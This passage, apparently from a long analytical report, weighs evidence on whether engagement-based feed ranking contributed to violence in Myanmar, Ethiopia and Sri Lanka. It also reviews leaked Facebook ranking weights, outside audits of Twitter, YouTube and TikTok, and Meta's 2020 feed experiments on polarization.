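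This is the strongest evidence from any of the inquiries, because it rests on technical records that tie specific posts to a specific organisation. It also makes Myanmar a weaker example of diffuse harm from normal operation, because an army that posts through disguised pages is clearly misusing the platform. The IIMM set out to identify who was responsible for the posts, so its analysis doesn't establish whether Facebook's ranking increased their audience.

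### Four causes that accounts of Myanmar merge

Accounts that say "Facebook's algorithm fuelled a genocide" usually run together four causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Main evidence in Myanmar | Natural remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking | Internal documents about Facebook in general, and an activist's account of how stickers spread posts | Change what the ranker rewards |
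| Weak moderation | One Burmese-speaking moderator in mid-2014, and slow responses to reports | Hire speakers of local languages and improve detection |
| Covert military campaign | Shared administrators and IP addresses across 43 pages | Find and remove the network |
| Access through a single platform | Facebook's near monopoly among people new to the internet | Support other sources of news |

Warofka reported that in the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's own systems found only 13% of the hate speech the company acted on in Myanmar. People reported most of the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, the figure was 63% of about 64,000 items, and the company had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages. These percentages leave out any hate speech that nobody found, so they don't measure what share of the total Facebook removed. Most people in Myanmar typed in a font system called Zawgyi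 instead of the international standard, which made automatic detection harder.

Moderation in Myanmar is still patchy. *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, by the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar, covers 232 hateful Facebook posts that the group's staff monitored during the year ending in July 2026. Half disappeared during the monitoring, but most of the rest stayed up even after the group reported them and appealed. The staff chose the posts themselves, so the proportions may not hold for hate speech on Facebook in general.

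The four causes also worked together, so nobody can divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. As an invented example, suppose 500,000 people saw a hateful post from a disguised army page. Of these, 300,000 followed the page and would have seen the post in a chronological feed, and the other 200,000 saw it because the ranker promoted it. Deleting the post at once would have prevented all 500,000 views, and so would closing the page beforehand. A different ranker would have prevented 200,000. Each figure correctly measures what one change would have prevented, but the three add up to 1.2 million views when there were only 500,000.

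### Evidence about ranking alone

Very little of the evidence separates ranking from the other causes. The closest to a direct observation comes from a peace campaign, Panzagar ("flower speech"), which Facebook supported with stickers that users could attach to hateful posts to show disapproval. One of the activists who promoted the stickers later reported believing that Facebook's algorithms counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed it to more of them.

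The story fits what engineers have described about ranking by predicted engagement, and it would be an example of harm from a ranker working as designed. But it is one activist's account, without figures for how many extra people saw any post.

The violence in Myanmar began in August 2017, so Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 cannot explain it. Anyone who blames ranking for the violence that year has to show how the earlier formula contributed to it.

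Hatred also spread without the help of a ranker. In September 2017, people forwarded chain messages directly to one another on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging app. Some warned Buddhists to arm themselves because Muslims were about to attack, and others gave Muslims the same warning about Buddhists. Local organisations alerted Facebook, but the messages were not removed until four days after they appeared. This was a failure of moderation, made worse because so many people used the same company's products.

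A chronological feed might not have helped much against Myanmar's army. Such a feed favours whoever posts most often, and a network that publishes the same material on many pages within minutes can easily fill it. The accounts that Facebook banned in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers, who had chosen to follow them, although many may have thought the accounts belonged to a pop star. Engagement ranking could have spread the army's posts beyond these followers, or it could have placed some of them below other content, such as family photographs. Without records of what people saw, nobody outside Facebook can tell which happened more often.

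Those records may still exist. Facebook preserved data from the pages it removed in 2018, and an investigator with enough of the company's logs could compare how many people saw each post with how many would have seen it in a chronological feed. This would measure amplification, which Amnesty asserts and BSR does not examine, though BSR's 2018 recommendations included research into how hate speech was distributed in Myanmar. The comparison would not show whether the additional views led anyone to commit violence.

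That last step depends on who committed the violence. Soldiers carried out most of it, and an army can order its troops to burn a village regardless of what the public has read on Facebook. Ranking is more likely to have influenced the vigilantes who joined in, neighbours who might have sheltered people, and a wider public that might have objected. This is consistent with the UN Mission's remark about a climate of receptiveness, but such gradual, widespread change is also the hardest kind to tie to individual posts.

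### Doubts about the standard account

Schissler accepts that Facebook may have helped to cause violence but thinks researchers have looked at too few kinds of posts. Most studies consider only content that attacks the Rohingya through hate speech or false claims. He argues that such content deserves a response whether or not it causes violence, because it violates values such as dignity and truth. The causes of violence are a separate question, and they may include posts that don't mention the victims.

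Schissler's main example is what genocide scholars call in-group policing: pressure on members of the majority to support a campaign against a minority, or at least to keep quiet. A post might shame a Buddhist trader for selling rice to Muslims. A hate speech filter would probably let the post through if it didn't abuse Muslims, but it could still frighten a hundred other traders. Schissler concludes that Facebook changed such policing by turning threats into public displays.

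He also recommends studying how such content accumulates, for instance by asking how often a person came across it on Facebook and elsewhere. This would test for diffuse harm better than tracing one rumour to one riot, but it would be harder to do. Sermons, songs, pamphlets and billboards carried similar messages in Myanmar, and someone who saw threats both on billboards and on her phone can't easily tell researchers which silenced her.

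The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *2023 Sudikoff Interdisciplinary Seminar on Genocide Prevention Background Paper* describes the research on platforms and the onset of mass atrocities as insufficient, apart from a few cases. Schissler describes Myanmar as a template that writers now use to explain other conflicts, so a mistake about what happened there could spread to accounts of other countries.

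### Ethiopia and Sri Lanka

Ethiopia's government fought a war against forces from Tigray, the country's northernmost region, from November 2020 to November 2022. In October 2021, Facebook users posted the name and photograph of Meareg Amare Abrha, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry, and falsely accused him of helping the Tigrayan side. His son Abrham reported the posts. In early November, gunmen shot the professor dead outside his home in Bahir Dar. According to his son, Facebook acted on the reports only after the killing.

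Amnesty International examined the war in *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) and concluded that Meta had again contributed to human rights abuses, this time against Tigrayans. It blamed both the ranking system and poor moderation in Ethiopian languages. Meta has responded to such criticism by saying that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, that it employs people with local knowledge, and that it reviews posts in the main Ethiopian languages.

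The mix of causes differed from Myanmar's. The war began after Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, so the change could be part of the explanation. Dependence on a single platform is a less convincing explanation, because fewer than one in ten Ethiopians used social media in 2021 and the government had cut most communications in Tigray itself. Meareg's death is also a poor example of diffuse harm, because he was a known victim of a few posts that his son had reported to Facebook. If the son's account is right, a moderator who read Amharic and acted promptly could have removed the posts before the attack, regardless of how they were ranked.

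In Sri Lanka, mobs attacked Muslims in February and March 2018 after rumours spread, including a false story that a Muslim restaurant put sterilisation pills in its food. The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook for about a week. It also blocked WhatsApp, which has no engagement-ranked feed. Facebook later commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Article One, and in 2020 apologised for the human rights effects of its platform's misuse. Like the violence in Mandalay, the riots followed particular rumours within days, so investigators could trace the sequence and a coupling test would probably have detected it.

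### The lawsuits

Rohingya refugees began parallel legal proceedings against Meta in the United States and the United Kingdom in December 2021. They sought $150 billion (The Jakarta Post, 2024). American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and the refugees argued that the American court should apply Myanmar's law if Facebook relied on that protection. Refugee groups in Bangladesh also asked Meta to fund a $1 million education project in the camps, and it declined.

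The Ethiopian case went to Kenya, where moderators for the region had worked. In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle (a former Amnesty researcher) and the Katiba Institute (a Kenyan legal organisation) petitioned the High Court in Nairobi. They asked for a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims of hatred on Facebook, more moderators, and changes to stop the algorithm from promoting incitement. Meta objected that a Kenyan court had no authority over it, but in April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The ruling did not decide whether Facebook's ranking had contributed to anyone's death.

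Courts can hold people responsible without determining how much harm they added. Opinio Juris notes that an international tribunal convicted executives of RTLM, a radio station that broadcast hatred before and during the Rwandan genocide, of crimes that included incitement. Direct and public incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so prosecutors did not need to calculate how many people would have survived without the station's broadcasts. A civil claim for compensation, however, usually requires proof that the defendant's conduct caused an injury. A relative of someone who was named and threatened in online posts may be able to prove this, but it is much harder for a refugee whose village was burned by soldiers after years of propaganda from many sources.

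### What a comparison would need

Investigations of this kind are good at establishing what a company knew and what it neglected. Dated warnings to Facebook and records of its staffing and response times show that its managers knew of a serious danger years before 2017 and did too little about it. Investigators can also show that Facebook contributed to the violence in the ordinary sense, by documenting that people who wanted to incite violence relied on the platform and reached large audiences through it.

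Researchers cannot easily tell how much of the violence in Myanmar would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the country in 2017 with a chronological feed, with a hundred moderators, or without Facebook. Studies of other countries have compared hate crime rates in places with more and less social media use, but that method is hard to apply to Myanmar because the attacks on the Rohingya were concentrated in one region and followed one army's decisions.

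The nearest available comparison is between Myanmar before and after Facebook became widespread, and it can be read in more than one way. Mobs and security forces attacked the Rohingya in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online, so violence against them could occur without a social media feed. The expulsions of 2017 were far larger. Between those years, Facebook became the country's main source of news, but a Rohingya armed group also launched attacks, the army planned its response, and a new government came to power that repeated much of the army's language about the Rohingya. These changes all happened within five years, and no investigator has been able to separate their effects.

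## Company documents and outside audits of feeds

Investigators of the violence in Myanmar had no records of what Facebook's ranker promoted. Some evidence from elsewhere bears more directly on the ranking. Facebook's staff ran tests that no outsider could run, and reporters obtained many of their memos, including those that Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. Outside researchers have also audited feeds by recording what a platform shows real or simulated users and comparing it with some alternative.

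### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Through 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less, and they kept posting fewer words and photographs of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a data scientist who said the company's teams never really worked out why. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which he said research had found to be worse for people's well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal training videos and memos, the company also made the change because staff feared people might eventually stop using the site.

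The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and gave points for each response to a post:

- 1 point for a like
- 5 points for an emoji reaction, a reshare without text, or a reply to an invitation
- 30 points for a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help tune the weights, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries, according to the Texas news station KVIA. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

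Suppose a wedding photo gets 100 likes and 2 significant comments, while a post accusing a mayor of corruption gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 significant comments. Ignoring the multipliers, the photo earns 160 points and the accusation earns 570, although nearly twice as many people responded to the photo. Facebook organized the feed to maximize these points.

One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. A user might therefore see a post partly because of what strangers were likely to do with it. A coupling test could detect this kind of link between users.

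The change worked for Facebook's business. In August 2018 tests, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. One memo also reported that posts from close contacts were more trustworthy and meant more to users than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had become worse.

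### What publishers and parties told the company

Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that the new formula rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking white people, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's self-care articles and animal stories struggled to reach readers, and he said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

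In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the team blamed Facebook's new ranking formula. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. A 2019 report from outside the company, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

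These accounts fit the model by Immorlica and colleagues, in which creators adapt to whatever the ranker rewards, but they are weaker as measurements. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Peretti had a reason to object to the formula, because BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017, and people would probably have been angry under any formula.

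Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", so a formula that favoured reshares would tend to favour such posts too. To measure the size of this effect, they had to change the formula and observe the results.

### The weight on anger

Facebook took three years to revise the weights its feed ranking gave to emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) lists the successive weights.

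| Period | Like | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook staff suspected a problem early, and one warned that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality news, toxic political posts and misinformation about politics and health. That April, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger. Managers considered lowering the weights of some reactions worldwide but dropped the plan at the last minute because they were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another. One employee had pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes may need posts that make people angry.

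In 2020, further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, and Facebook finally cut the reaction's weight to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change.

This is some of the best evidence in the documents that the ranking itself promoted harmful posts, because the feed improved after Facebook changed the formula. It also suggests that Facebook had gained little from the old weight. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large the improvements were, and some of the improvement may have come from other changes Facebook made at about the same time. It raised the weight on "love" and "sad" reactions to 2 and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes.

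Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the article's headline, arguing that Facebook had not singled out anger because all five new reactions had the same weight. Reason (2021) added that people clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. At five points each, those clicks would make about 55 billion points for love and 2 billion for anger, compared with 63 billion for likes.

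The critics are right that the formula did not favour anger over love, though the headline suggests it did. But the totals are a poor guide to any particular post, because angry reactions clustered on certain posts. On those posts, they could account for most of the score even if they were a tiny part of the site's traffic.

Merrill and Oremus also describe an engineering fault. When Facebook judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but scores had no cap, and a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. Unlike the weight on anger, this was a safety mechanism that didn't work, and a conventional test of each component might have found the fault.

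### Fixes that Facebook adopted, weakened or refused

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed slowing "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Later, Facebook's integrity team, which worked to improve content quality, tested a reduction in downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) for political and health posts. False content spread less in early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. It was also making such changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

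The team wanted to extend the change to everything else. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". About 16 months later, in August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

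An earlier proposal, called Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the reach of posts that Facebook's most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Someone who reacts to 1,500 posts influences the ranking much more than someone who reacts to 15, and *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reports that the most active accounts were also far more partisan than average. Some were on the site for 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, worried that the proposal would penalize publishers with enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%.

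Common Ground, a team set up to reduce polarization, warned in 2018 that some of its proposals were "antigrowth", and it later disbanded. Kaplan told the reporters that he had approved some changes to improve civic discussion and had been trying to bring discipline and rigour to the rest. That aim is reasonable, since ranking changes can have side effects and engineers' politics may influence them. But managers tended to weaken or refuse proposals that reduced both harmful content and engagement. Their decisions were deliberate choices about a working system, which supports the argument's fourth premise, that the harm came from normal operation.

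### Extremist groups and Facebook's recommendations

In a 2016 presentation, Monica Lee, a Facebook researcher and sociologist, said the company's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. This is the most famous number in the leaked documents. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that she also found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook, most of them private or secret.

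People often repeat the 64% figure without its context. Mozilla's *The majority of extremist group joins on Facebook*, for example, leaves out that the research concerned Germany. Other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem went beyond Germany, but the 64% is not a worldwide estimate.

The figure also includes people who would have found the same group through a search or a friend if it had not been recommended. Interpreting it requires a comparison with ordinary groups. If recommendations also produced 64% of joins to gardening clubs, the tools promoted groups in general and did not favour extremist ones. They would still have helped extremist groups grow, but the remedy would be to exclude those groups from recommendations, not to change what the tools optimize.

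Facebook declined to tell the reporters what it had done about the presentation. Zuckerberg said in 2020 that the company tried not to recommend groups that broke its rules or were polarizing. According to Mozilla, Facebook later announced that it would stop recommending political groups. Horwitz (2023) reports that Facebook placed limits on groups around the 2020 US election, but that it regarded them as temporary and some of its researchers wanted stronger ones.

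### Research on well-being in court filings

Lawsuits have since revealed internal research on users' mental health. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a filing by US school districts suing Meta and other platforms. The filing describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study that Meta carried out with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then abandoned the work and withheld the result. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

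Meta's objection could be right, because participants know they have left Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. Even if the result is accurate, it reflects leaving all of Facebook, including messages, groups and advertisements, so it does not show the effect of ranking alone.

### How leaked documents can mislead

Haugen, reporters and lawyers all chose documents that supported a concern, and the public can't see the ones they passed over. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook denies sidelining research on site's divisiveness* (2020) quotes Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, making this complaint about the 2020 article by Horwitz and Seetharaman. He said the reporters had used "a couple of isolated initiatives" to suggest that Facebook didn't care, while ignoring its significant efforts. When the article on the 2018 formula appeared, Facebook spokesman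 Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Many of the company documents are preliminary. One slide from 2018 reads "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", but such slides are written to persuade executives and present conclusions without the analysis behind them. Integrity staff's job was to look for problems, so their memos describe more harms than benefits.

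These doubts matter less for specific records than for claims about Facebook's overall effect on society. A dated ranking weight or a record of a manager's decision is reliable even in a biased selection, and Meta hasn't denied the main ones. Its spokeswoman confirmed in 2021 that the weight on anger was still zero. The broader claims need the missing context, much of which Meta could supply by publishing the tests behind the memos. Few careful critics make the claim that Stone's reply addresses, that the formula created the division, and the formula could have worsened the division without creating it.

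### Audits of Twitter and X

Outsiders can compare a platform's output with a chronological feed, even though they can't change its formula. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) reports the largest such comparison, by a team that included Twitter staff. The control was nearly two million daily active accounts that the company had kept on chronological feeds. The ranker amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left in six of seven countries. It did not seem to favour the extremes over moderates. The company has since changed its owner, its name and its ranking model.

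For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues had 806 American Twitter users install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement ranker had chosen for each user, and covered the screen while it did so. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed in random order. The next table gives the main differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations.

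| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.24 SD would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was more hostile than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 57% of the time. For anger, where the difference was 0.47 SD, the engagement tweet would be angrier about 63% of the time. These differences are modest, but the ranker applied them every time someone opened the app.

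The results in the last two rows test the claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that engagement is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed to those in a chronological feed. But they liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's, even though Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

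Milli and colleagues then built a third feed by re-ranking each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user said they wanted to see more like them. This feed had less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed did not significantly improve how users felt about their opponents. Asking users what they want would therefore make feeds more pleasant for them without necessarily reducing hostility toward the other side. A larger pool of tweets might have given better results, because users may welcome civil posts from the other side and the twenty may have included few of them.

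The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users as a whole. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the ranker influences what creators post and had already affected which accounts people followed. Its effect on follows could make the two feeds more alike and so hide part of the ranker's influence.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, repeated the comparison with a different measure. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American users of X, asked the users which of 19 basic values they held, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the ranker promoted from among these ran slightly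 against their values, with an average correlation of −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. A second study found much the same gap between the parties.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the cause. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and Twitter's 2023 code gave replies a heavy weight. A Democrat who argues with a post about strict rules may therefore see more of them. This loop is plausible and resembles the Myanmar activist's story about stickers, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies were only 6.8% of engagement events, which suggests about 65 replies. They call for further tests of the mechanism.

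### YouTube's push and its viewers' pull

Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Earlier audits had seemed to support critics who said for years that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. In those audits, bots that blindly followed the recommendations ended up with politically slanted videos, but few people watch YouTube that way. *Systematic review* found that most such audits took no account of how YouTube tailors its suggestions to each viewer.

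In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices. They gave bots the viewing history of a real person. One bot then watched what that person had watched next, while others chose among YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. Suppose the person's next 50 videos included 20 partisan ones and a rule-following bot's included 12. The person's own choices would then account for the extra 8.

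On average, the bots that relied on the recommender watched less partisan content than the real people. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. In another test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, and after about 30 videos YouTube's sidebar recommendations no longer reflected their earlier preference. The homepage changed more slowly. A runaway loop of the kind that Jiang and colleagues simulated would be hard to sustain if recommendations adjusted this quickly, though a person's own tastes might take longer to change.

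This is good evidence that the recommender doesn't lead the typical viewer down a rabbit hole, but it doesn't show that the recommender is harmless. The baseline is what people chose while YouTube was already recommending videos to them, so it can't show what they would have wanted if YouTube had never had a recommender. The recommender could also have led a few viewers to worse videos without noticeably changing the average.

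Audit results also depend on the topic. *Exploring YouTube’s Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* reports very few recommendations of anti-vaccine videos to people who started from a World Health Organization video. YouTube's policy of removing false claims about vaccines may explain this result, since the audit tested moderation and ranking together. The audit also found that browsers with no history were poor substitutes for real users, who received more pro-vaccine content than the automated tests suggested.

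### TikTok before elections

On TikTok, users choose less of what they see, because the main feed is almost entirely recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, created new accounts every week from April to November 2024 and made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They had most accounts play up to 400 videos from channels supporting one party for a day, then play whatever TikTok recommended for six days. Of 567 attempted runs, 323 succeeded, yielding over 280,000 recommendations.

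Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of this imbalance came from videos attacking a party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%.

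Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of what the TikTok feed would have contained if public engagement counts, such as likes, comments and plays, had determined it. The actual skew was larger than the models predicted. This makes the finding more striking as evidence of an imbalance but less useful as evidence about engagement ranking, because publicly visible engagement does not explain the result. TikTok's private data, such as how long people watch each video, might explain it.

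The training videos could also have caused some of the difference. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok might have inferred that an account preferred independent commentators and recommended more of them, along with more of their attacks. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up about 23% of the distinct videos recommended.

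Audits before Germany's February 2025 election found a lean in the same general direction. *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (Benton, 2025) describes a study in which nearly three quarters of the partisan content that TikTok and X recommended to German users favoured the far-right party AfD. A neutral ranker would also give a large share to a party that posts more videos, or more popular ones, so the raw share is weak evidence about the software. Election audits can also be very small. Over five days, Democracy Reporting International used five test users to collect 1,000 videos from TikTok and Instagram, 431 of which concerned the election.

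Not all platforms lean to the right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports an audit of YouTube with 360 bots. If engagement ranking had a built-in political direction, the lean should be more consistent across platforms.

### What the feed is compared with

The Twitter and YouTube findings seem to conflict because the studies used different baselines. Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with the latest posts from the same accounts, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with what people went on to watch. On a hypothetical platform, partisan posts might make up 20% of the chronological feed, 25% of the ranked feed, and 35% of the posts a keen partisan picks for herself. The first comparison would correctly show that the ranker amplifies partisan content, and the second would correctly show that it moderates what she sees.

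The first comparison matters more to a company deciding whether to replace its ranker with a chronological feed. The second is more useful for understanding why a particular man watches hours of conspiracy videos. The case against exempting narrow systems depends mainly on the first, because that case requires evidence that ranking adds something to what people would otherwise have seen.

The outside audits don't measure harm. Ibrahim and colleagues say they studied what TikTok delivered, not whether it changed anyone's attitudes. Their audit would record the same exposure whether a viewer scrolled past a hostile video, laughed at it or became more attached to the party it attacked. Milli and colleagues went further and asked readers how each tweet made them feel about their political opponents, but they asked right after each one, so the answers can't show whether the feeling lasted.

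## Experiments that change what people's feeds show

To learn how the posts in a feed affect people, researchers have to change some feeds and leave others alone. If they choose at random whose feed to change, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. Most of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

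### Three changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

The debate starts from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the US election of November 2020. *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), a news item from Princeton's school of public affairs, describes the terms of the collaboration: the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse them only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds and could not censor the findings. Three of the experiments changed what consenting users saw for about three months.

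| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 36% of views from such sources, down from 54% | None detected |

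The first experiment comes closest to the comparison that critics of engagement ranking ask for. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed and left the others with the platforms' normal ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly. According to Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023), the team wrote that its findings "rule out even modest effects" and suggested looking offline for causes of polarization, such as partisan media and rising inequality.

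On Facebook, the chronological feed contained fewer uvncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends than the ranked feed, but also more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a note on the 2020 studies, points out that, according to the paper's supplement, Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. Some of these changes might make people more hostile and others less, so a net effect near zero could result from several effects cancelling out.

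The experiment on reshares removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had linked to misinformation and violent content, from participants' feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. Their polarization did not change, but they knew less about the news. Andrew Guess, the lead author, explained to Princeton that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Slowing reshares, which Facebook's staff had proposed in 2019, may therefore leave people less informed about the news.

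Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber theory, which holds that people grow more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. Among American adults who used Facebook at least once a month, the median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from ones with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their feed from their own side. Political content made up only about 7% of the median feed.

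In the treatment group's feeds, the researchers ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower, political or not, as far as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. In the treatment group, the figures were 255 and 92. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than posts from the other side. Treated users also reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate, as if to make up for the missing ones.

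None of eight measures of political attitudes moved significantly. Seven of the eight estimates lay within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups was significant either, whether people were grouped by political ideology, political sophistication, digital literacy or what they had been seeing on Facebook. This counts heavily against the simplest echo chamber hypothesis, at least over three months. But the treatment removed only about one uncivil post a day, because uncivil posts were 3% of what people saw to begin with. The result is therefore compatible with the view that feeds do harm by showing people insults rather than by showing them allies.

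### Meta's emergency measures

After the election, while the chronological experiment was still running, Meta made temporary changes to its feed-ranking algorithm, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) counts 63 such changes during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The control group was therefore no longer seeing Facebook's ordinary feed, and the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report this.

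Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta, covering views of links to more than a thousand news sources. The share of those views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March. The original experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which made algorithmic ranking appear to protect users from misinformation.

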